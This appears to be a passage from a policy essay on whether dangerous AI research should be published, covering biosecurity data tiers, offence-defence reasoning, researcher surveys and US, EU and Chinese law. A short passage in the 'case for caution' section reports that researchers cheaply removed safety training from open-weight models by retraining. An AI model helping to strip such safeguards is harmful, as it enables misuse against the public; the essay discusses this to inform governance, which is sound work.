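| Changes which hosts an agent infects | Becomes so cheap that many more people can misuse it |
| Makes a population more susceptible | Makes people more dependent on AI-generated content |

Some have concluded that research on generative AI, including language models, could count as dual-use research of concern. But biologists use that category to pick out a few experiments from thousands. A category that covers an entire field does not help a researcher decide whether a particular paper is dangerous.

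Earlier in the paper, Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggested a stricter criterion. They pointed out that a kitchen knife can also do harm, and that "dual use" might therefore require a demonstrable potential for harm on a large scale. Applying this criterion to individual papers would have made the category much smaller. But they wanted the label mainly for its political and symbolic value, and did not think it should stop research. They recommended measures such as testing models for misuse and marking AI-generated text, but did not say which results researchers should withhold.

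They also acknowledged that when the approach was used in biology, few scientists could in practice follow official guidance to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible".

The Partnership on AI suggested sorting research into risk levels, like the biosafety levels that determine which precautions laboratories take. Its list of warning signs included techniques that make an activity vastly easier to scale, research that enables a machine to impersonate human capabilities, and radical departures from common model designs. The Partnership offered the list as incomplete, and only as a reason for extra scrutiny. As a rule on what to publish, the list would cover far too much, because imitating human capabilities is the aim of much of the field, and a radical new design is the kind of general advance whose consequences the Partnership thought too numerous to predict.

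### Viral data and biological models

Rules are easier to write for AI models in biology, because some of the danger depends on identifiable data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that such models will keep needing large biological datasets. Developers can therefore leave out the data that would teach a model about dangerous viruses.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes two models whose developers left viral data out of training. Removing viral proteins from the training data of ESM3, which designs proteins, made it noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses. The makers of Evo 2, which learns from genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the model did badly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. Its performance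 on other organisms did not depend on that data in the same way, so excluding the data was a much narrower restriction than withholding the whole model.

But anyone who has the missing data can train the model on it. Some of the same researchers trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, and it became better at predicting their genetic sequences and which variants of the COVID-19 virus could escape immunity. Evo 2's developers could not prevent this because they had released its parameters.

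Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to control the data itself. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | What the data could teach a model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals change hosts, survive in the environment or avoid detection |
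| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment |
| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than natural strains |

Level 0 data would stay unrestricted, and controls would become stricter at each level above it. For especially sensitive data, approved researchers would send their programs to a secure computer system and receive only results that someone had checked. Health researchers in England already use patient records in this way. The parameters of any model trained on highly hazardous data inside the system would have to stay there.

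The scheme would cover only newly created data, so the many viral sequences already in public databases would stay available. Officials would also lift restrictions on a pathogen that was causing a major outbreak, because quick sharing would then save lives. Bloomfield and colleagues admit they are assuming that a model needs data closely related to its task. Some models already use a virus's genetic sequence alone to predict how well it will reproduce, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels are mainly meant to protect. If such models keep improving, the levels will need to change.

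*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, a January 2026 report from the biosecurity programme of the American non-profit NTI, applies the same idea to finished tools. Under its approach, riskier tools would have tighter limits on who may use them. In chemistry, *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* treats models that predict properties such as toxicity as a separate category.

These proposals come much closer to a usable rule than a general definition of dangerous AI research would. The data levels still require someone to forecast what a model might learn, but each level comes with examples of the data it covers, such as measurements of how strongly a virus binds to human cells. A virologist could usually tell where a new dataset belonged. Bloomfield and colleagues also want experts to turn the levels into objective classifications that people can apply without forecasting for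 themselves. They argue that good control of the data would make it safer to release models openly, so a narrow restriction might allow more openness elsewhere.

### What generality rules out

A "field-wide" rule can mean one that covers every dangerous result in the field, or one that binds everyone in the field on one subject. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the second kind. It binds anyone who holds data on nuclear weapons but does not restrict most of physics.

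The first kind of rule is nearly impossible for machine learning because the field's methods are so general. Any definition wide enough to include a better training method would include much of the field's ordinary work, and authors could not tell beforehand which papers were dangerous. But the second kind could still work. A law could forbid anyone, in a company or at home, from publishing a model designed to propose chemical weapons. The researchers behind the 2022 study, Spiez Laboratory and the journal all agreed that some details should stay out of print, without needing a definition of dangerous AI.

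Narrow rules would leave a serious gap because researchers could still freely publish general advances, which improve every specialised tool, including the harmful ones. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) note in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* that scientists are combining biological models with general-purpose ones. The gap may therefore grow, since restricting one specialised model will achieve less if a general model can do the same work.

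Still, a rule can be worth having without preventing every harm. Machine learning's generality is a good explanation for why no rule covers all of its dangerous research, but it does not explain why the field has no binding rule even on a subject as narrow as designing nerve agents.

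## Do AI researchers agree that publishing can be dangerous?

AI research may lack binding rules on publication, even on narrow subjects, because researchers disagree about whether publishing does harm. Most accept that people could misuse the field's work. But while criminals can learn a new method from a paper, the people who have to stop them can learn it too, so researchers who all want to prevent harm can still disagree about whether to publish it.

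### Attackers and defenders

In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe set out a way to weigh these two effects, which they called the offence-defence balance of a piece of knowledge. The balance depends mainly on:

- whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from each other;
- how well attackers and defenders can each understand and use it;
- whether a defence exists, and how cheaply and quickly it can reach everyone who needs it.

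Suppose 100 criminal gangs want to use a new method, and nobody will build a defence until someone discloses the method.

| | Software flaw | Imitating a voice |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs that get the method without publication | 80 | 10 |
| Gangs that have it after publication | 90 | 60 |
| Share of those gangs that the defence stops | 90% | 20% |
| Gangs that still succeed after publication | 9 | 48 |

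Publishing the software flaw cuts the number of successful gangs from 80 to 9. Publishing the voice program raises it from 10 to 48. In general, publication reduces the number if the defence stops a larger share of gangs than this:

1 − (gangs with the method before publication ÷ gangs with it afterwards)

For the software flaw the answer is about 11%, which almost any patch would achieve. For the voice program it is about 83%.

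Heartbleed, a flaw in a popular encryption library that let strangers read parts of a server's memory, resembles the first column. A Google engineer and a Finnish company found it independently in 2014, so attackers might well have found it too. The library's maintainers released a patch on 7 April, the day the flaw became public. Within about a day, thieves used the flaw to steal the social insurance numbers of about 900 Canadian taxpayers, so disclosure did some damage. But by late May only about 1.5% of 800,000 popular encrypted websites were still vulnerable.

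The telephone fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive with artificial speech resembles the case in the second column. Few fraudsters could have invented the technique, but many could run someone else's program. Software that detects artificial speech might protect some victims, but Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that using it might mean monitoring people's calls, paying for a lot of computing power and putting up with false alarms about genuine callers.

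Publishing a detector can also help attackers. Researchers published Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to help others recognise such text. When they used their detector to discard the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect, unless the detector was first trained on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers had borrowed too many arguments from computer security, where coordinated disclosure usually works. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI for withholding GPT-2, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a language model, he said the danger of such models was a reason to release them, as in computer security.

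That reasoning can fail even for locks. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete fix was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks all over the world. Shevlane and Dafoe expected many AI problems to be similarly difficult to fix, because AI can imitate people in everyday dealings that are hard to change. They tentatively concluded that publication would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases.

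Their conclusion rests on reasoning and examples rather than measurements, and they left out every benefit of publication except security. The balance may also have shifted since 2020. Some of the most worrying abilities of AI in 2026 involve attacking software, which people can patch, so the comparison with computer security fits better than it did for GPT-2, provided that defenders can install patches as fast as AI finds flaws.

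### Four disagreements

In 2019, Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya tried to work out why people arguing about GPT-2 so often talked past each other. They thought a few researchers might value openness so highly that they would oppose any restriction on principle, but that most researchers' views on restrictions probably depended on more specific beliefs.

Researchers disagree about how much harm misuse could do. A researcher who expects misuse to produce more spam will accept less inconvenience to prevent it than one who expects it to produce a new weapon.

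Researchers also disagree about whether withholding findings works, as cryptographers did over the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI kept secret in 2026. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI与Anthropic加强最强模型管控，不公开密码学研究方法* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, gives both sides. Bruce Schneier wanted the companies to publish because he thought other researchers could soon use other AI systems to find the same weaknesses, and might have done so already. Nick Sullivan, a cryptographer formerly at Apple and Cloudflare, agreed that others might reproduce the findings but thought secrecy would still give defenders time.

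A third disagreement is about what people lose when researchers publish less. Whittlestone and Ovadya warned that restricting publication could give a few wealthy groups and countries too much control over AI. They also noted that researchers rarely publish everything someone would need to run their system, often for practical or commercial reasons. So the choice is seldom between complete openness and secrecy.

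Finally, someone who thinks today's models are harmless may still want to practise restraint before dangerous ones arrive. OpenAI gave a similar reason for completing the staged release of GPT-2. In 2019 it was reasonable to object that such models might be decades away, but that objection is much less convincing now that AI has found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet.

### What researchers say in surveys

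In autumn 2019, 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML answered a survey about AI governance. A strong majority thought machine-learning institutions should review research for possible harm before publishing it. However, researchers who support such reviews may still object to their conclusions.

Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, surveyed language researchers between April and June 2022. Of the 48 respondents, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Nearly a third took no steps to prevent misuse. The next most common answer, at about 23%, was to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support, so some of the inaction may reflect a lack of help.

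Kaffee and colleagues also cited a larger 2022 survey of the field, in which 59% agreed that it was unethical to build systems that are easy to misuse. That majority is probably too small to support a rule with penalties.

*Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) reports an October 2024 survey of a mailing list of 400 to 500 people who work on programs that write text. Only 23 replied. Several mentioned scams or disinformation, but one called the question "ridiculous" and compared the technology to matches, a hammer and a kitchen sink. Suggestions for reducing the danger included releasing as much as possible as open source so that others could examine it. A rule against release would therefore forbid what some researchers consider a precaution.

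*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey. In June and July 2024, the team emailed nearly 100,000 people who had written AI preprints and received 4,260 usable responses, about three-quarters of them from people at universities and research organisations. About 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

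When researchers were asked for their single biggest worry, the most common answer was malicious use, named by 10.6%, while 3.4% named existential risk, such as human extinction. When they could choose several harms from a list, disinformation and cybercrime were both among the top three, so the low figures do not mean that most researchers dismiss misuse.

Most respondents also wanted advanced AI models to be open source, although the survey did not define the term. Two-thirds thought the creators of AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. Many respondents must hold both views, which are hard to reconcile because creators can no longer control how others use a model once it is public.

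People who care about the subject are more likely to answer such surveys. All these researchers also replied before the break-in at Hugging Face and the secret cryptography findings of 2026, so their views may have changed since.

### The case for openness

Outsiders find problems that a system's makers miss or prefer not to mention. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) compares AI companies to the software firms that once threatened people who reported flaws. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid or discourage tests that would reveal flaws, and some researchers have had to cut parts of their findings.

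Scientists also need to check each other's results. If a company changes or withdraws a model that it offers only through its website, nobody can repeat an experiment on the old version, whereas a downloaded copy stays the same. *Beyond Release* (2025) lists reproducibility and data security among the main reasons for openness. Openness helps with data security because a hospital that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send patients' records to anyone else.

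Published models matter most to people who could never afford to train one. A university in a poor country can adapt a downloaded model to a local language that large companies neglect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as evidence that advanced AI need not belong only to rich countries and multinational companies. It also argues that merely restricting such models may make AI harder to observe without making it proportionately less dangerous.

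Secrecy also concentrates power. If only three or four companies have the best models, they decide who may use them and for what, and everyone else depends on their judgement and security. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* calls a small number of closed models "single points of failure" and argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. NVIDIA gains from wider use of these models because it sells the chips that run them, but its argument does not depend on its motives. Academic advice in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) makes a similar point about code that demonstrates an attack, saying that criminals will take the time to rebuild it if they have to, while defenders are usually too busy.

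Advocates of openness therefore ask for evidence of marginal risk, meaning the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and older models. Without that comparison, the argument for restricting a release could also justify closing a chemistry library. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the agency also recommended that the government prepare to monitor models and act if they became more capable.

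These arguments are strong for most research, but they do not all apply to the most dangerous results. Cryptographers who attack a cipher help its users by exposing weaknesses, but engineers who improve a published voice-imitation program may only make it better at deceiving people. The worries about poverty and concentrated power also apply far more to general models and methods than to something like a recipe for a nerve agent, because poor universities do not need one.

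### The case for caution

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open models as a valuable source of innovation but stresses that each release gives people permanent access to what the model can do. It proposes basing each release decision on specific safety tests and delaying release when a model fails them.

The safeguards that developers build into a model do not solve this problem, because anyone with the model's parameters can remove them by retraining it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes how researchers removed the safety training from a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Another group needed only about a hundred training examples to undo a model's safeguards. A third did something similar to a closed model through a service that let customers retrain it, but a company can withdraw such a service.

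Child abuse images are probably the clearest evidence of serious harm from published models. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material online, reported nearly 3,000 illegal AI-generated images from a single forum. Offenders could legally download the software they needed and run it offline, where no company could see what they were doing.

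There is also good evidence that people misuse AI for hacking, but much of it concerns closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese government had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Anthropic had never published the model, so publication cannot have caused the attacks. But the hackers had to use Anthropic's computers, so the company could detect the attacks and ban the accounts, which it could not have done if they had downloaded the model.

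Advocates of caution also respond to the demand for proof of marginal risk by pointing out that few developers look for it, so a lack of evidence is little reason to think a model is safe. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one had undergone all four kinds of testing that the paper recommended, and most had undergone none.

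Authors who recognise a danger often do little about it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined papers on AI agents that attack computer systems. In 57% of them, the authors acknowledged that others could misuse the work, but only 15% of the papers reported countermeasures, and half released code or prompts (the instructions given to the model). Of the 31 papers that acknowledged the danger, 77% reported no specific countermeasure. Some authors may have been careless, and others may have believed that releasing their code was the best way to help defenders, but a count of papers can't distinguish between these reasons.

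### How disagreement blocks a rule

Two researchers who both want to reduce voice fraud could disagree about publishing a detector even if they agree on all but one of the numbers in the second column of the table. Suppose the first thinks a published detector would stop 90% of the gangs, and the second thinks 20%. Publication would leave 6 successful gangs by the first estimate and 48 by the second, compared with 10 if nobody published. The first researcher would see a rule against publishing as a way to protect criminals, and neither a penalty nor a promise that everyone else will comply would change that view.

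The disagreement also makes a rule difficult to apply. If a conference appointed both researchers as reviewers, its decision would depend on which of them was more persuasive. Physicists in 1940 had less to argue about, because there was no good defence against an atomic bomb and, as Shevlane and Dafoe observed, the design of a uranium enrichment machine does not help anyone build a better shelter.

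Evidence could settle some of these disputes. Researchers could deposit dangerous results in a sealed archive and record how long others took to find the same thing, which would test Schneier's expectation that secrecy fails quickly. Experiments could compare how well novices do a risky task with a new model and with only their existing tools. Fraud investigators could record which programs criminals used and whether they had downloaded them. The results would probably differ by subject, and might support restrictions on voice imitation, for example, but not on finding software flaws.

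Evidence about whether publishing is dangerous will always be incomplete. If a laboratory withholds a method and nobody misuses it, some researchers will credit the secrecy and others will conclude that the method was harmless, as happened with GPT-2. Some experiments are also too dangerous to run in full. Researchers can't ethically ask novices to make a working nerve agent, for example.

Other disputes are about values. Two people might agree that releasing a model would help a thousand poor universities and add a 1% chance of a disaster, and still disagree about whether to release it. Measuring the benefits and risks can make that choice clearer, but the field would still need an agreed way to decide how much risk to accept on other people's behalf.

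## What may governments forbid researchers to publish?

Governments often limit the risks people impose on each other, for example by approving drugs or setting speed limits. The US government has much less power over what scientists publish, because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech and of the press. Courts have left room for narrow restrictions, but Congress has not written one for AI papers. The main recent rules in the United States, Europe and China apply to AI models and the companies that offer them.

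### Prior restraint and the hydrogen bomb

American courts are more suspicious of prior restraint, which stops people from publishing at all, than of punishment after publication. In 1931 the Supreme Court suggested that a government might still stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 the Court refused to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he would have allowed an order only if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country or its people.

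Eight years later a judge decided that an article met this test. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, asked the Department of Energy to check the accuracy of an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials replied that parts of it were restricted data, the nuclear information that American law has kept secret since 1946, and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

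In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin sided with the government. He accepted that nobody could use Morland's article to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement. But only five countries had the weapon, and he thought the article could help a medium-sized country get one sooner. Morland had used public sources, but Warren found that choosing and combining the right facts had taken skill, and that some of the result appeared nowhere else. The same reasoning could cover an AI paper that combines several published techniques into a working method.

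Warren gave three reasons for treating the case differently from the Pentagon Papers. The Papers were historical documents, the government had not shown that they threatened security, and no specific law forbade their publication, whereas the Atomic Energy Act forbade the disclosure of restricted data. He also reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but the damage could later be repaired, while wrongly letting it publish might help to cause a nuclear war.

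Warren would have preferred not to rule. The Federation of American Scientists had urged a settlement, warning that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, could produce similar conflicts. Warren offered to appoint a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge, all with security clearance, to go through the disputed passages. The two sides did not agree, so on 26 March he ordered the magazine not to print the passages until the court had fully decided the case.

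*The Progressive* asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to lift the order against its article because the article's three main ideas were already public, but Judge Warren refused. Other newspapers then published the information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article in November 1979, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No higher court decided whether the order was constitutional. Warren had written that he would have issued the order even without the Atomic Energy Act, but a trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts.

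A government trying to stop an AI paper could cite this case, but it would have no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. It would also struggle to show direct and immediate harm from most machine-learning research. It might be able to show such harm from a tested recipe for a new nerve agent, but almost certainly not from a faster training method.

### Is code speech?

Much AI research appears as code or trained models, which American law may protect less than papers. The best-known case began when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence for his paper, his program and his plain-English instructions for writing the program. After he sued, the department dropped the requirement for the paper but not for the rest. Putting the program online counted as an export because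 foreigners could download it. Later rules would have let him print the same code in a book without a licence, but he would still have needed one to distribute it on a floppy disk.

In May 1999 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority found that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a prior restraint. The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle, Bernstein's encryption program, would immediately endanger national security.

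The judges objected mainly to how the licensing worked. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy, and they had no more specific criteria to follow. They had 90 days to decide, but could avoid the deadline by referring the application to the president. An applicant who lost could not go to court. A scheme with clear criteria, short deadlines and a quick appeal to a judge would have had a better chance of being upheld.

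The court stressed that its decision was narrow. It did not rule on object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, and said that much software is not expressive. The dissenting judge saw even source code mainly as a tool, because most people who want encryption code want to use it rather than read it.

The ruling is weaker than its fame suggests because the Ninth Circuit later withdrew the opinion, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The court had agreed to rehear the case before more judges, but the government relaxed its export rules in January 2000, before they decided. Later that year, in *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

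A model's parameters are harder to classify, because people can't read ideas in billions of numbers. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argued that parameters work mainly as instructions to a machine and so are more like object code. Another article in Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, replied that language models are models of expression and have a good claim to count as speech. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, accepting that some laws on AI models could be unconstitutional without treating every safety law as suspect.

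Rozenshtein's view seems more convincing for the weights themselves, since people download a model to run it. But researchers also study models to learn how they work, and a court might see a ban on sharing them as a restriction on science. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends that any licensing scheme for weights include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights count as speech. Those protections would make a court less likely to strike down the whole scheme years later.

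### The promise to leave fundamental research alone

The US government has also limited itself by policy. In the early 1980s, fearing that the Soviet Union was copying American technology, it used export rules and an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended, according to Physics Today. Professional societies protested. A National Academy of Sciences study had meanwhile concluded that much technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities and open science.

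In September 1985, President Reagan issued a directive, NSDD-189, titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to work ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the research, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. The agency may restrict unclassified work only if a statute allows it.

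This is why officials in 2011 could only classify the H5N1 bird flu papers or ask for cuts. The Defense Department later repeated that classification was "the only appropriate mechanism", according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The directive covers only federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, so it doesn't apply to a company that pays for its own work. Agencies can still review and classify a project after it has started, and a president could revoke the directive without asking Congress. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) makes a much vaguer commitment that protecting sensitive science must respect Americans' liberties and not slow innovation too much.

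Officials can normally classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it. Information about nuclear weapons is an exception, and some policymakers have suggested classifying AI research the same way. Officials could classify AI work done under a defence contract, but they would need a new statute to make a private company's discovery secret, and a court order to stop someone who insisted on publishing it.

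American export controls have a similar exclusion for science. They generally do not apply to information already public, or to the results of fundamental research that the authors intend to publish. In 2001 COGR, an association of research universities, described this exclusion as covering both who may take part in university research and who may read it. An American biologist in Ron Fouchier's position would therefore probably not have needed the export licence that the Dutch government demanded.

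The government can get more control through contracts. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an agreement that required Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, to submit his writing for review. The Court also let the government take his earnings from a book he had published without permission. People with security clearances often sign such agreements, so the NSA's idea of requiring clearances for sensitive cryptography could restrict papers without a new law on publishing. Ordinary research contracts give the government less power. In 1991 a federal court struck down a contract term that required Stanford University to get NIH's approval before publishing preliminary results on an artificial heart.

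### Export controls on models

The Commerce Department's export controls of January 2025, the first on AI weights, covered closed models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The rule exempted published weights, so a company might have needed permission to share its model with one foreign partner but not to publish it for the whole world. *The Open-Weight Paradox* compares this to restricting access to a factory while its blueprints are online.

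The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply. It promised a replacement, but Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* noted that its form and timing were unknown.

The next major intervention came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), this included the company's own foreign employees. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

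The U.S. government imposed export controls on Anthropic's latest AI models. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about security weaknesses in Fable 5 (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The government lifted them after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, and Fable 5 returned to public use on 1 July (Addington, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*).

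On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. The company objected to this as a long-term arrangement, according to Stratfor's *Laissez Faire Licensing*.

These steps did not restrict papers. Four weeks after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and AES without needing approval from a licensing office.

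### Does this amount to licensing?

In June, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies for early access to their strongest models. Officially, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or government approval before release, according to a clause cited in NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*.

In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) nevertheless called the result a de facto licensing system. The administration had not released the framework it wrote under the order, so outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to see it, or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. Two think tanks with different politics had already reached similar conclusions. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework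 voluntary "in name only", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described a preapproval regime that companies had not chosen.

The description is fair, since two leading companies held back products until officials were satisfied. Stan (2026) reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* that a senior Pentagon official saw such controls as a continuing way to restrain AI companies. But an ordinary licensing system tells applicants what they must do to get a licence, and this one has no published criteria. The Ninth Circuit found the same fault, among others, in the encryption rules. The system would be very hard to defend in court if judges treated access to a model as speech, but companies that depend on officials' goodwill may never challenge it.

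Export controls would also be hard to apply to open-weight models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls work only at certain points in the process. Officials would have to act before publication, when the constitutional objection is strongest.

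### Europe, the American states and China

Other recent laws mostly require AI companies to reveal more.

| Law | What it covers | Main duties | Treatment of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | AI systems and general-purpose models on the European market | Technical documentation, a public summary of training data, and risk assessment for the most powerful models | Exempts models made only for scientific research, and most development work before release |
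| California's law, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, with most duties for companies earning over $500 million a year | Published safety plans, a report on each new model, and notice to the state of serious incidents | No review of papers |
| New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers of similar models | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | No review of papers |
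| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Services offered to the public in China | Controls on content, and security assessments for some services | Exempts research that does not reach the public |

The AI Act rewards some publication by exempting developers from some of its paperwork if they release a model under a free licence, with its parameters and a description of its design. The exemption does not cover models powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model, but it has no similar power over a paper.

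California lets companies remove details from their published safety documents to protect public safety, national security or trade secrets. They must explain in general terms why they did so and keep the full version for five years. This is a sensible way to combine disclosure with restraint, and a conference could ask the same of authors who withhold part of a method. New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm, but the state dropped that ban when it brought its law closer to California's. President Trump has tried to discourage state AI laws with an order issued in December 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

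China has the legal means to be stricter. Since 2020 its list of technologies that need an export licence has included some AI techniques, such as speech synthesis and personalised recommendations. It is unclear whether posting a model online for free would count as an export. The list did not stop Moonshot AI from releasing the open-weight model Kimi K3. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) gives the release date as 16 July 2026.

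### How much the law explains

The First Amendment is a good explanation for why the US has no rule requiring every AI researcher to submit papers for government approval. The government could not impose such a rule, because courts would almost certainly treat it as a prior restraint on a whole science. The amendment also makes officials cautious about narrower rules, since they might spend years defending them in court.

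American free-speech law does not seem to be the main obstacle, because the European Union and China have no general rule on dangerous AI papers either. European human-rights law allows restrictions on speech that are necessary for national security or public safety, and the Dutch government used export rules against a flu paper, yet the EU exempted research from the AI Act. China's government censors a great deal and already forbids people to publish unpatched security flaws, but it has let its companies give away some of the world's strongest models. Governments in both places want the economic benefits of AI, and like everyone else, they find it hard to say which papers are dangerous.

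Even in the United States, the government has legal options it has not used. Congress could pass a narrow law against publishing information such as tested instructions for making a chemical weapon that an AI model had designed. Such a law would stand a better chance in court if it defined the information precisely, set short deadlines and made the government prove its case to a judge. Since 1999 it has been a federal crime to spread instructions for making weapons of mass destruction while intending that someone use them for violence, but that law does not apply to a scientist who publishes in good faith.

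The government could also avoid most of the constitutional problem by attaching conditions to research grants. Crootof suggested in 2019 that funders could require a thorough risk assessment before awarding a grant, and that the law could make people liable for harm their technology causes. A condition on planning raises fewer free-speech objections than a veto over the finished paper, and biology has had such conditions for decades. Machine learning has no equivalent that applies across federal grants.

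The First Amendment also gives researchers little protection when their employer cooperates with officials, because it restricts only the government. Officials can often keep an AI result secret by persuading a few executives, as the NSA reportedly did with cryptography in 2026, and a judge then has nothing to review.
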